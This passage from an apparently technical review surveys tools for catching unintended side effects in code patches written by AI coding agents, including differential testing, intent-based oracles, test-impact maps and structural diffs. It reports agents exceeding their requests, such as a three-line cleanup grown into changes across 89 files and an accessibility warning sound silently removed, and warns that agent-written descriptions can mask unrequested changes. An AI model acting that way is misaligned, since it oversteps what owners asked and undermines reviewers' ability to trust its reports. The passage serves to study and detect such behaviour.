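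Other maintainers want improvements kept separate. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, the issue was about removing three lines of dead code, and the agent produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files. In another, the task was to raise a timeout in an unreliable test, and the maintainers told the agent to "limit the changes to absolute minimum". Unrequested refactoring in the agents' patches was associated with a lower chance of compiling and had no significant association with solving the issue.

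*Agentic Refactoring* recommends putting cleanup in separate commits or pull requests, because mixing it with other work makes it harder to verify that behaviour stayed the same. Some developers also keep fixes for possible bugs out of unrelated pull requests. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) includes a case in which CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer, reported a potential issue and the developer rejected the suggestion as "beyond the scope of this PR".

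A checker therefore needs to know the team's policy. For the shop patch, with one extra test added for illustration, the two policies would lead to different advice:

| Part of the patch | Team welcomes small improvements | Team wants them separate |
|---|---|---|
| An extra test for the search page | Accept it | Move it to another pull request |
| Unit B: renamed variable | Accept it | Move it to another pull request |
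| Unit C: shorter timeout | Ask the owner | Move it to another pull request and ask the owner |
| New rounding on invoices | Ask the owner | Ask the owner |

For a team that welcomes improvements, the checker mainly has to identify edits that change behaviour. For a stricter team, it also has to untangle the patch into groups of related changes, and at Atomizer's level of accuracy it would put more than a third of the changed statements in the wrong group. Neither team can solve the invoice problem by moving Unit A to another pull request, because the task requires Unit A.

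## Can running the old and new code reveal unintended changes?

The shop's existing tests don't reveal the new rounding on invoices. Printing an invoice for 2.345 with both the old and new programs would reveal it, because the total changes from 2.34 to 2.35.

This is differential testing, which means running the same input on two versions of a program and comparing the results. Nobody has to work out the right answer in advance, because the old program supplies an answer to compare with. Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, define a difference using each version's output (o) and the type of error it raises, if any (e). A test shows a behavioural difference if

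e_old ≠ e_new, or neither version raises an error and o_old ≠ o_new

People usually change a program because they want it to behave differently, so a difference between the two runs may be intended. A test of the cart also gives 2.34 before the patch and 2.35 after it, as the owner asked. Reporting every difference would flag almost every successful bug fix. A tool therefore needs a second step that separates the differences the request allowed from the rest.

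### How Testora checks a pull request

Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, describes a tool called Testora that carries out both steps for Python projects. It skips pull requests that change only documentation or tests, as well as those that change more than three source files. For the others, it works as follows:

1. Give a language model the diff and the names of the changed functions, and ask for ten tests of normal use and ten of corner cases. Testora asks twice, with slightly different versions of the diff, so it gets up to 40 tests. They may call only public functions, because users of a library can't call the others.
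2. Run each test on the old and the new version. Drop it if the outputs are the same or if both versions fail.
3. Run the remaining tests again, and drop any whose difference disappears.
4. Shorten each test by deleting lines from the end for as long as the outputs still differ.
5. Show a language model the test, both outputs and the text of the pull request, and ask five questions about the difference.

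Testora reports a difference only if it passes five checks by the model: the difference is noteworthy rather than just a matter of wording, it is unlikely to come from randomness, the test uses only public functions, the documentation allows the test's inputs, and the difference does not match what the developer intended. The first four checks filter out differences that would not matter to users, and only the last concerns scope.

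Testora found an unintended change in SciPy, a scientific computing library. A pull request added support for other array types to a function that computes entropy. This should not have changed any results, but the result for a list of 14 whole numbers went from 2.3588 to 2.5285. SciPy's developers had merged the pull request without noticing the change, and they fixed it after Pradel reported it. Another SciPy pull request changed the last few digits of a result. Testora classified that difference as intended because the pull request was meant to improve precision.

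Pradel ran Testora on 525 pull requests from four Python libraries, and it found a difference in 100 of them. Over several rounds of testing, it identified 30 pull requests with unintended changes. Of these, 19 introduced a bug and 11 accidentally fixed one. The accidental fixes were also out of scope, but few maintainers would want to undo them.

To measure how well the questions work, Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand, 139 as intended and 25 as unintended. The table compares the five questions with a single question about intent.

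| Model | Precision, one question | Recall, one question | Precision, five questions | Recall, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 91% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 72% | 69% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 45% | 50% | 55% |

With GPT-4o-mini, asking the single question catches nearly all the unintended differences but also flags about half of the intended ones. Asking the five questions flags only about 11 of the 139 intended differences but misses 10 of the 25 unintended ones, because one reassuring answer is enough to dismiss a difference.

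These models are old by late 2026, but a newer one did not obviously help. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of Testora with GPT-5-mini on 400 other pull requests, in which 7 of 22 warnings were right (32%). This isn't directly comparable with the 58%, since unintended differences may have been rarer in the second set.

### Getting tests to reach the changed code

A test can't reveal a difference if it never runs the changed code. One pull request to Keras, a deep-learning library, changed a single line, but every test that Testora generated stopped with an import error before reaching it.

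Hu and colleagues built DiffTestGen to avoid such failures. It gives the language model instructions for importing and calling each changed function. If a function is private, DiffTestGen follows the call graph backwards until it reaches public functions, and gives the model the five shortest routes. After running the tests, it marks the changed lines that no test has reached and prompts the model to write more tests.

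DiffTestGen found a difference in 350 of 439 pull requests, compared with 251 for Testora using the same model. Generating 100 initial tests instead of 20 raised Testora's total only to 277. Most of DiffTestGen's gain came from telling the model how to reach the code, which alone raised the total to 330.

In 70 pull requests, only DiffTestGen found a difference. Most of these differences were intended. Testora's questions flagged seven of the 70 as possible regressions, and five of those were real bugs.

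DiffTestGen uses the caller rule from change impact analysis, but the way it chooses routes to the edited code suits ordinary bugs better than side effects. In the shop, `money.round_price` is a public function, so the tool would call it directly with 2.345. The result would change from 2.34 to 2.35, and the model would probably classify this change as intended. The effect on invoices appears only in a test that calls `invoice.render`. To find side effects, a tool should test every feature in the impact set, even when there is a shorter route to the edited code.

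### Listing what should stay the same

Testora uses the purpose of a change only after finding a difference. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents ORION, a tool that has a language model work out the intent before it writes any tests. For each edited function, ORION makes one list of behaviours to preserve and another of behaviours to change, based on the pull request text, the old and new code, and automatic checks for risky edits such as a removed parameter or a changed default value. The model then writes tests for both lists and adds more for any items the first batch missed.

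The list of behaviours to preserve matters most when a fix breaks the ordinary case. A pull request to yt-dlp, a video downloader, was meant to handle dead Vimeo links in Patreon posts. It added a check that the link worked, but passed the link in a format that the checking function couldn't read, so working links failed the check too. Tests of dead links would not have found the problem. One behaviour on ORION's list was that posts with working links should still download, and the test for this passed on the old version and failed on the new one.

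ORION also judges differences more strictly than Testora. It first applies fixed rules. For example, identical results are harmless, and a test that takes twice as long is a regression unless the slowdown was intended. For the rest, a language model answers five yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether there is a difference. ORION flags a test if there is a difference and at least one of the other four answers indicates a problem. It flags the pull request if it flags any test. It should therefore miss fewer regressions than Testora but raise more false alarms.

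Fu and colleagues tested this on a new benchmark of 154 Python pull requests, half of which introduced a regression. ORION, Testora and the single prompt in the table all used DeepSeek-V3.2. The last row, added for comparison, shows how a tool that flagged everything would score.

| Method | Regressions found (of 77) | Clean pull requests flagged (of 77) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
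| ORION | 49 | 34 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 13 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Testora | 18 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Single prompt | 14 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Codex | 14 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Flagging everything | 77 | 77 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

ORION has the highest F1 of the real methods, but flagging every pull request would score higher, so F1 is a poor guide on this benchmark. Claude Code classified slightly more pull requests correctly, 96 against ORION's 92. ORION found 17 more regressions than Claude Code but raised 21 more false alarms, which might suit a reviewer who would rather check false alarms than miss regressions. ORION used a cheaper model than Claude Code did, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better with the same model.

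Some of the correct flags were correct by luck. Two of the researchers compared each tool's evidence with the regressions that developers had reported. The evidence matched in 38 of 49 cases for ORION and 6 of 18 for Testora.

The benchmark also contains only regressions that somebody noticed. Fu and colleagues found them through issues in which a developer named the pull request that caused the problem. They counted a pull request as clean if no bug fix touched its lines in the following year and two reviewers found no evidence of a regression. If nobody had complained about half-cent differences on invoices, the shop patch could have counted as clean.

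ORION's lists help mainly by guiding which tests to write. When the researchers had the model write tests directly from the diff, recall fell from 0.64 to 0.26. When they kept the tests but withheld the lists and the stated intent from the final judgement, recall fell only to 0.61, a drop within the normal variation between runs. A description of the intended change may therefore be more useful for deciding what to test than for making the final judgement.

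Fu and colleagues also ran ORION on 1,459 recently merged pull requests from four projects. It raised 28 warnings, nine of which no longer applied because later changes had removed the behaviour. Nine of the other 19 looked like real bugs. Maintainers have confirmed eight of these, and the last is still under discussion. It comes from a SymPy change that removed checks for imaginary values, much like the agent's SymPy patch described earlier.

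The low number of warnings is hard to reconcile with the benchmark, where ORION flagged 44% of the clean pull requests. At that rate, it would have raised more than 600 warnings. The mix of changes may have been very different, but the gap makes it hard to predict how many warnings a new project would get.

### Comparing versions with assertions

A simple comparison can't find a fault that both versions share. One pull request to marshmallow, a data-conversion library, was supposed to make it accept file addresses such as `file:///etc/passwd`. Both the old and new versions rejected the same address with `FILE` in capitals, so comparing their results for that address would show no difference.

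Le-Cong and colleagues' tool, PatchGuru, detects such faults by writing assertions about how the two versions should be related. If a patch should make a function f return one more than before, the assertion is

f_new(x) = f_old(x) + 1

Other assertions require the old and new code to give the same result for inputs that the patch should not affect. PatchGuru puts both versions of the edited function into a small program and runs the assertions on a range of inputs. When an assertion fails, PatchGuru uses a language model to judge whether the fault is in the patch or the assertion.

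The marshmallow bug is an incomplete fix, not a side effect, but the same method can find side effects. A patch that fixed how Keras handles partly filled batches also made it silently accept certain mismatched data. PatchGuru detected this because it had inferred that both versions should raise an error.

On 400 merged pull requests, PatchGuru raised 39 warnings, of which 24 were correct. Seventeen of the correct warnings were for bugs in the code, and in the other seven, the code's behavior was desirable but the description was wrong. Without the review by a language model, the tool would have raised 195 warnings with an estimated precision of 13%.

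PatchGuru accepts only pull requests that edit a single function. It did worse on Fu and colleagues' benchmark, where it completed 33 pull requests and found 2 of the 12 regressions among them, with 5 false alarms. ORION also found 2 regressions, with 6 false alarms.

Testing a function on its own can also cause false alarms. Eight of PatchGuru's 15 false alarms came from inputs that the function would never receive in real use. In the shop, passing 2.345 to `tax.report` would be a similar mistake, because it only receives whole cents.

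### Asking the author

Meta uses a similar approach on its own code. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes "hardening" tests, which pass when a tool writes them and guard against future mistakes, from "catching" tests, which are meant to fail on the change under review. Meta (2026) presents catching tests as a response to agents producing code faster than traditional testing can handle.

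*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to write tests that pass on the old code but fail on the new code. The simpler method treats the new code as if it were faulty and looks for any such test. The second uses a language model to predict what could go wrong when implementing the change, plants each of those mistakes in the old code, writes tests that detect them, and then runs the tests on the real change. The second method produced a failing test for 7.9% of changes, compared with 4.0% for the simpler one.

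Most of these failures reflect intended changes, so Becker and colleagues filter them with language models and fixed rules. One rule treats any change in behaviour as suspicious if the author meant only to restructure the code. The filters cut the number of failures people had to review by about 70%.

For the most promising failures, the team sent the engineer a short question instead of a test. For example, they might point out that an expression used to be true and is now false, and ask if that is expected. They contacted 41 engineers, and eight confirmed a real problem. Four of the eight problems would have caused serious failures. The other engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss the question. People had already selected these 41 cases, so the share of real problems among all the failing tests would probably be lower than this 20%.

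In the shop, one such question about the new invoice total would show whether the owner wants invoices to match the cart.

The four research tools take about 9 to 16 minutes per pull request on average, and model usage costs less than 25 cents. The total would still be large at Meta's scale, so the company generates catching tests overnight and only for changes that seem risky.

### Testing the shop patch

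Differential tests of the shop would give these results:

| Test | Old version | New version | What the difference means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart total of 2.345 | 2.34 | 2.35 | The owner asked for it |
| Checkout for the same cart | charges 2.34 | charges 2.35 | The request implies it |
| Invoice for 2.345 | prints 2.34 | prints 2.35 | Side effect |
| Invoice for 1000.005 | thanks the customer | asks for a bank transfer | Side effect |
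| Tax report on whole cents | same | same | No effect |
| Shipping quote from a fast server | returns a quote | returns a quote | None found, although there is a side effect |
| Shipping quote from a server that takes 10 seconds | returns a quote | stops with an error | Side effect |

Running the code removes the false alarm on tax that the call graph and the list of selected tests both raised. It doesn't remove the one on checkout.

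Finding the invoice change depends on choosing the right amount. If a tool picks amounts with three decimal places at random, one in ten ends in 5, and half of those have an even digit before the 5. One amount in 20 therefore exposes the change, and 20 random invoices have a

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

chance of including at least one. A language model that has read the patch could choose 2.345 straight away. The bank-transfer message is harder to find, because with three decimal places the only amount that triggers the change is 1000.005. A forward slice from the rounding edit would help here, since it includes the condition that compares the price with 1000.

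Only a test that simulates a slow server would reveal the shorter timeout. The tools described here would probably not generate such a test, and Fu and colleagues say ORION may miss faults involving remote services. ORION would at least detect the edit if the timeout is a default parameter, because it checks for changed default values. For this kind of change, reporting the new value to the reviewer may work better than trying to trigger its effect.

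Once a test shows a difference, a tool can revert the units one at a time to find which one caused it. For the invoice total, it is Unit A.

### When an agent wrote the patch

These studies tested changes from the normal history of open-source projects and from Meta's code, and people probably wrote most of them. Two experiments described earlier ran differential tests on agents' patches. Goel and colleagues' probes compared a patch with and without each unneeded unit, and Wang and colleagues' tests compared agents' patches with the developers' fixes. Both experiments used the developers' solution to help judge the differences, but a reviewer of a new patch doesn't have that solution.

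The tools for everyday use judge intent mainly from the text of the pull request. This makes sense when the person who decided what to change wrote that text, but an agent often writes it instead. If the shop's agent wrote that it had shortened the timeout to make pages load faster, Testora could classify the lost shipping quotes as intended, even though the owner never asked for them. For an agent's patch, a tool should take the intent from the owner's request rather than the agent's description.

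Tests that a model generates from the patched code may also accept a side effect as correct. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), researchers planted faults in three Python projects and checked how long generated tests kept enforcing them. After further pull requests, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a generated test that required the faulty behaviour. The projects' own tests caught only 14% to 30% of the faults, although the researchers regard these figures as lower bounds.

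In the shop, such a test would expect an invoice for 2.345 to show 2.35, so it would fail if someone restored the old rounding. Running the test on the old version before saving it would reveal the difference while the owner could still reject the change. Meta's catching tests avoid this risk because they fail on the new code and so can't be merged with it.

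## Does impact information help the agent or the reviewer?

An accurate list of affected code helps only if the agent or the reviewer acts on it. An agent that sees the list before submitting a patch could run the right tests or choose a narrower edit, and a reviewer could check the affected code as well as the edited code. Several experiments have compared agents that had this kind of information with agents that didn't. There is less evidence about reviewers.

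### TDAD's map from code to tests

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, tested a tool that shows an agent which existing tests its edits put at risk. The tool builds a graph of a Python project, with files, functions, classes and tests as nodes. The edges record which code each file contains, function calls, imports, class inheritance, and which code each test exercises. The tool infers the test links mainly from file names and folders, so `test_cart.py` counts as testing `cart.py`. This method is cruder than those used by the test-selection tools described earlier.

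When files change, the tool scores each test it can connect to them:

score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

Both numbers depend on how the test connects to the changed code. If it connects in several ways, the tool keeps the highest score.

| Connection to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test exercises it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| The test depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
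| The test reaches it through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| The test imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

Scores of at least 0.8 count as high priority and scores from 0.5 to 0.8 as medium. By default, the tool selects at most 50 tests. Alonso and colleagues chose the constants by judgement and then tuned them, so a score of 0.658 doesn't mean a 65.8% chance of failure.

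The agent gets a text file, `test_map.txt`, instead of the graph. Each line links a source file to a test file. The agent also gets short instructions to fix the bug, search the file for related tests, run them and repair any failures. In the shop, a search for `money.py` should lead the agent to the invoice tests, which reach the rounding function through a call. But those tests pass, so the agent would have no reason to change its patch.

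The main experiment ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model compressed to run on consumer hardware, on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One group of runs used the default prompt. A second added instructions to write tests before code (test-driven development), and a third added both those instructions and the map.

| | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | Test-first instructions and map |
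|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Previously passing tests that broke | 562 (6.08%) | 799 (9.94%) | 155 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 (30.2%) | 25 (33.3%) | 25 (33.8%) |

Alonso and colleagues describe the fall from 6.08% to 1.82% as a 70% reduction in regressions. They conclude that a small model benefits more from information about which tests to check than from instructions to write tests first.

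### Two tasks account for most of the reduction

The share of patches that broke something rose from 30.2% to 33.8% (the paper prints 33.3%, but 25 of 74 is 33.8%). Agents with the map also produced no patch, and so couldn't break anything, on 26 tasks instead of 14.

The large fall in broken tests comes almost entirely from two tasks in Astropy, the astronomy library. With the default prompt, the agent broke all 322 tests on one (astropy-13977) and all 80 on the other (astropy-8872). Together these make up 402 of the 562 failures. The paper lists the counts for five tasks with severe regressions, which makes it possible to recalculate the rates without them:

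| Tasks included | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | Test-first instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |
| Without the two Astropy tasks | 160 of 8,843 (1.8%) | 715 of 7,638 (9.4%) | 143 of 8,214 (1.7%) |
| Without all five listed tasks | 156 of 8,491 (1.8%) | 112 of 7,035 (1.6%) | 143 of 8,214 (1.7%) |

Neither Astropy task is good evidence for the map. On the first, the agent with the map broke only 12 tests, but the agent with test-first instructions and no map broke 4. On the second, the agent with the map submitted no patch.

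The evidence for the apparent harm from test-first instructions is just as weak. Three Django tasks account for 603 of the 799 failures, and the agent with the map submitted no patch for any of those tasks. Alonso and colleagues suggest that this agent chose not to submit patches when the map showed a high risk. But the agent without the map submitted no patch for 25 tasks, compared with 26 for the agent with it, so the map is unlikely to be the reason.

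Removing the worst cases after seeing the results can bias the comparison, because it excludes the patches most worth preventing. The number of patches that broke every test fell from three with the default prompt to one with the map, but counts this small could easily differ by chance, and the researchers did not test for significance. In *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey of test-driven methods, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) warn that overall improvements can hide different outcomes across tasks and denominators. TDAD's headline result hides both kinds of difference.

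The experiment also can't show whether the map prevents side effects in patches that otherwise work. Alonso and colleagues report that no patch both solved its task and broke a test. That may just be because of SWE-bench's usual rule that a task doesn't count as solved if a test breaks.

A second trial tested the map with a different small model on 25 tasks. With the map, the model solved 8 tasks instead of 6 and produced 17 patches instead of 10. No tests broke with or without the map, so this trial can't show whether the map reduces regressions.

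Between the two trials, Alonso and colleagues had an agent tune the tool on ten tasks. The largest gain came from cutting the instructions from 107 lines to 20, which appeared to raise the share of tasks solved from 12% to 50%. A score of 12% is impossible on ten tasks, so the starting figure probably comes from a different set of tasks. Shorter instructions leave a small model more room for the code, and this gain did not come from better impact analysis.

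The remaining claim is that a map might help a small model avoid its worst patches. The researchers did not test a frontier model, which might already find the relevant tests without help.

### Searching for affected code after an edit

*StateHarness* tests a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code. When the system's search lists code that a signature change or file deletion may affect, the agent inspects each result, records whether it needs attention, and reviews these notes before finishing. This resembles the self-audit described earlier, but also covers code the agent may have forgotten to edit. The system also logs the agent's progress and sometimes starts a separate model session to check for overlooked evidence.

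The researchers tested it on sequences of refactoring tasks and on 37 sequences of bug fixes:

| | Claude Code | Claude Code with StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring sequences completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Checks on imports passed | 82.7% | 94.4% |
| Checks on documentation passed | 90.9% | 100% |
| Checks on call sites passed | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| Previously passing tests that broke | 16 | 23 |

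The system helped agents remember ripple edits to imports and documentation. It made no difference to edits at call sites, even though finding callers is one of the search's main purposes. Claude Code already passed most of the call-site checks, so there was little room for improvement. The share of refactoring sequences completed rose from 29.4% to 35.3%, which is probably a gain of one sequence, since those figures match 5 and 6 out of 17.

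The system fixed about 13% more bugs but broke 44% more tests, so the extra fixes do not fully explain the extra broken tests. Both counts of broken tests are small, however. The experiment also compares the whole system with plain Claude Code, so it can't show what the search contributed to either the gains or the broken tests. The system made the bug-fixing runs about 28% slower.

Edits inside a function's body, such as the shop's Unit A, normally don't trigger the search, which is likely a weakness. For the same reason, the search would probably miss the SymPy patch that skipped a check for imaginary coordinates. It might catch Unit C if the timeout is a default value in the signature of `http.fetch`, but not if the function sets the timeout in its body.

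One bug from the bug-fixing tests resembles the shop's problem. In sqlglot, a library that translates between database languages, the parser rejected reserved words in one part of a query. Claude Code and StateHarness both found the cause and changed parsing code that several database languages share. Claude Code ran the tests for Snowflake, the database in the bug report, and stopped when they passed. Its patch broke ten other tests. StateHarness prompted its agent to rerun the tests covering the modified files, and a test for a different database, Databricks, failed. The agent then replaced the broad change with a narrower one that broke nothing.

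In this case, running more tests was the useful step. Pan and colleagues found something similar in sequences of three tasks: whether the earlier tests still passed predicted trouble in the next task, while none of the structural properties they measured in the agent's earlier change did. They recommend that agents run the tests from earlier tasks before declaring a new one finished, while a failure is still easy to repair.

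Running tests can still miss affected code that a dependency search might find. In a case from *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, a 12-line change to jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages, meant that five tests in three files needed updating. Codex CLI discovered two of them, in a different package, only when it ran the full test suite. It missed another because that test still passed. The test removes line breaks before comparing results, which hid the change in formatting. A list of tests that depend on the changed code could have included this test.

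### Choosing between patches

Impact analysis can also help a system choose between several patches for the same task. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition*, describe RAIM, which adds features to Python projects. It plans five designs and writes a patch for each. It then chooses one as follows:

1. Follow the code graph from the edited functions and classes to report how many places call them and how much other code they depend on.
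2. Use the same graph to select existing tests, and run those that passed before the patch.
3. Generate and run new tests for the requested feature.
4. Have a language model score each patch from 0 to 2 on five criteria, including safety for callers and the risk of regressions. The model then compares these assessments and picks a patch.

One task was to add an option to Pylint's diagram tool that controls whether standard-library classes appear. A patch from a competing system, Agentless, filtered these classes out while reading the program. This lost information about the user's own classes that inherit from them, so the diagrams no longer showed inheritance correctly. RAIM chose a patch that hides the classes only when drawing the diagram.

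Liu and colleagues removed parts of RAIM in turn and reran it with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 114 tasks. Converted from percentages to numbers of tasks, their results are:

| Version | Tasks solved | Tasks in which no existing test broke |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39 | 98 |
| No impact-based evaluation of patches | 26 | 88 |
| No graph search when locating the edit | 34 | 97 |
| One patch instead of several designs | 24 | 80 |

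When a language model chose directly from the patches, without the impact-based evaluation, the number of tasks with broken tests rose from 16 to 26. This is the strongest evidence among these experiments that impact information can reduce regressions. But the evaluation combines the report on callers with the results of existing and newly generated tests, and the tests might account for most of the benefit. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that removes only the report.

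The graph did little to prevent regressions when RAIM used it only to decide where to edit, so it seems more useful for checking a finished patch, at least in this system. Generating more patches helped only up to a point. When RAIM went from five designs to nine, the number of tasks with at least one correct patch rose from 44 to 46, but the number in which RAIM picked a correct patch fell from 39 to 33.

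Ranking candidate patches avoids some false alarms about scope. If every candidate for the shop changes the charge at checkout, that effect doesn't influence the choice. A patch that applies the new rounding only inside `cart.total` would probably rank above Unit A on safety for callers, because it doesn't change invoices. That patch suits the original owner, but it would be the wrong choice for the second owner, who assumes that invoices match the cart.

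### Getting agents to use a dependency tool

Agents often ignore dependency tools, even when told to use them. *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding* (Paipuru, 2026) tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a tool that lists the files directly connected to a given file. Two files are connected if one imports the other, inherits from a class in it, or creates objects defined in it. The paper compared this setup with Claude Code alone and with Claude Code given a prompt that listed files ranked by matching keywords. All 30 tasks concerned one web application with 40 source files. The paper measured the average share of the necessary files that the agent opened or edited.

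| How the necessary files relate to the request | Claude Code alone | With keyword ranking | With dependency tool | Trials that used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They share its keywords | 90.0% | 100.0% | 88.9% | 6 of 27 |
| Chains of imports connect them | 79.7% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 0 of 30 |
| They have no words in common with it | 76.2% | 78.2% | 99.4% | 31 of 31 |

In one task from the last group, the agent had to add a logger parameter to a base class. The file that creates the objects also had to change, but nothing in the request pointed to it. The dependency tool listed that file immediately.

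The 99.4% is less impressive than it looks because Paipuru defined this last group as tasks whose necessary files only the graph would reveal, which favours a graph tool. The score also counts opening a file as success, even if the agent then edits it wrongly. Agents used the tool in every trial of this group only after Paipuru improved the prompt. Across all the groups, they did not use it in 58% of trials, despite an explicit instruction to call it before editing.

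Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the information directly in the code as comments. On medium-sized projects, the comments raised the share of tasks solved on the first attempt by 3.4 percentage points, but added about 10% more input text. In projects where a few functions have very many callers, listing only each function's callers, and not the functions it calls, worked better. A search for side effects needs the same list of callers.

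Dependency tools don't reliably save money. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave one called CodeGraph to four combinations of agent and model, hoping to stop the agents from rereading code. The results were inconsistent, and in the worst case the cost per task rose by 28%. The tool's long answers gave the model more text to read, and having the tool changed how Claude Code divided work among its helper agents. Short written advice on avoiding wasteful habits worked better and cut costs by 8% to 42%.

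An agent that only has to answer questions about a project can use much less text with a graph. In *Codebase-Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 with graph tools used about a tenth as much text as with ordinary file search, and its answers scored 90% as high. The graph was better at ranking functions by their number of callers in 19 of 31 programming languages, while file search was better at finding every call to a function in 10. Finding every caller matters more for detecting side effects than ranking functions does, so an agent should probably use both.

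### Structural diffs for reviewers

*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the developer what an agent changed by drawing a map of the program's main parts and the connections between them after each round of edits. Colours and counts show which parts and connections are new, modified or removed. The developer can start with the whole system and zoom in on a single component.

Twelve regular users of coding agents tried Rasoi for a week on their own projects. Nine were graduate students, two were software engineers and one was a mechanical engineer. The researchers set no tasks, so participants used the maps while adding features, moving databases, fixing bugs and reviewing other people's code. They answered a short question each day and gave an interview at the end.

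The maps exposed several problems. One participant asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". The map showed that one item had disappeared, which turned out to be a short sound that warned users. The request had said nothing about removing the sound, so its removal was a clear out-of-scope side effect. Another participant asked an agent to divide a program into modules, but the map showed no new parts, and the program was broken when the participant ran it. A third found that an agent had extended a model-testing program without updating the scripts that load and evaluate the model.

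Participants also used the maps to confirm that nothing unexpected had changed. Ten of the 12 said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the system, but only two said it made them trust the agent more.

A study without a control group can show that people sometimes notice side effects with such a map, but not that they notice more than they would with an ordinary diff, where the deletion of the warning sound might also have been visible. Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate Rasoi's value from that of line-by-line diffs or written summaries. The study also doesn't show how many side effects participants missed. Greater confidence could even be harmful if it leads a reviewer to stop looking too soon.

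Another concern is that the coding agent writes the maps. If it leaves out a component or a connection, the developer may never learn of the change. It would be safer to have a separate program build the map from the code itself, for the same reason that a checker shouldn't rely on an agent's description of its patch.

For the shop patch, a sufficiently detailed map would mark the rounding, cart and remote-server modules as modified. The remote-server module would stand out, as it did in the call graph. To find the invoice problem, the owner would have to notice that rounding is connected to invoices and ask whether that mattered. The map shows which parts of the program changed, but not that a value changed from 2.34 to 2.35.

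Extra information also takes time to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports randomised trials at Meta of a different tool, which writes patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who saw the patches took longer than the control group, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches so that reviewers saw them only on request. A list of affected features might also work best when shown on request. Eight of Rasoi's 12 users said it was most useful at particular moments, and they mainly opened it after large changes or failed attempts to fix a bug.

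## What do false alarms cost, and how many are acceptable?

Every tool described so far sometimes flags an effect that isn't there, or one that the owner wanted. At the least, a wrong flag takes time to check. In the shop, a reviewer has to read `tax.report` to learn that its flag is wrong. Meanwhile, the patch and any work that depends on it have to wait. If the reviewer or a tool acts on a wrong flag, the patch can lose code that it needs, as happened when Goel and colleagues pruned agents' patches. People who have checked several wrong flags may also stop reading the right ones. This loss of trust is the hardest harm to measure, but companies have seen it with static analysis tools that warn about likely bugs.

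### Warnings at Google and Facebook

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get Google's developers to use FindBugs, a tool that looks for common patterns of faulty Java code. In 2006, a team put the warnings on a dashboard, which few people visited. The team then filed bug reports for the most important warnings. During one week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings, but developers fixed only 640 of the problems (16%). Many of the others were real bugs that weren't worth fixing. Finally, the team posted warnings as comments during code review. False alarms made developers lose confidence in the tool, and Google dropped this version in 2011.

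In Tricorder, Google's later system, at most 10% of the warnings from a code-review check may be "effective false positives", which are warnings that developers see but do nothing useful about. Checks that stop a program from compiling may have none. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning, and the Tricorder team switches off a check when too many people find it unhelpful. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and Tricorder received about 250 "Not useful" clicks.

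A correct warning can still be an effective false positive. One Google check warned when a text-formatting function received too many arguments. About once a week, someone reported that the check was wrong, although it was right every time. The reports stopped when the team reworded the message to explain that the function accepts only one kind of placeholder. The flag on the shop's `checkout.pay` would be another example.

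Sadowski and colleagues say that the 10% limit was at first somewhat arbitrary. They think it suits developers well, and other companies use a similar limit for similar systems, but it is based on experience, not a calculation of costs.

The timing of a warning also affects whether developers act on it. Facebook first ran its analysis tool, Infer, overnight and assigned developers 20 to 30 of the problems it found. They fixed almost none, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms. When Infer instead commented on new changes during code review, developers fixed more than 70% of the problems, with the same analysis and the same rate of false alarms. The developers explained that they no longer had to interrupt other work to think about the code, and that the warnings now concerned changes they had just made. This advantage may be smaller for an agent's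 patch, since the person reviewing it may never have had the code in mind.

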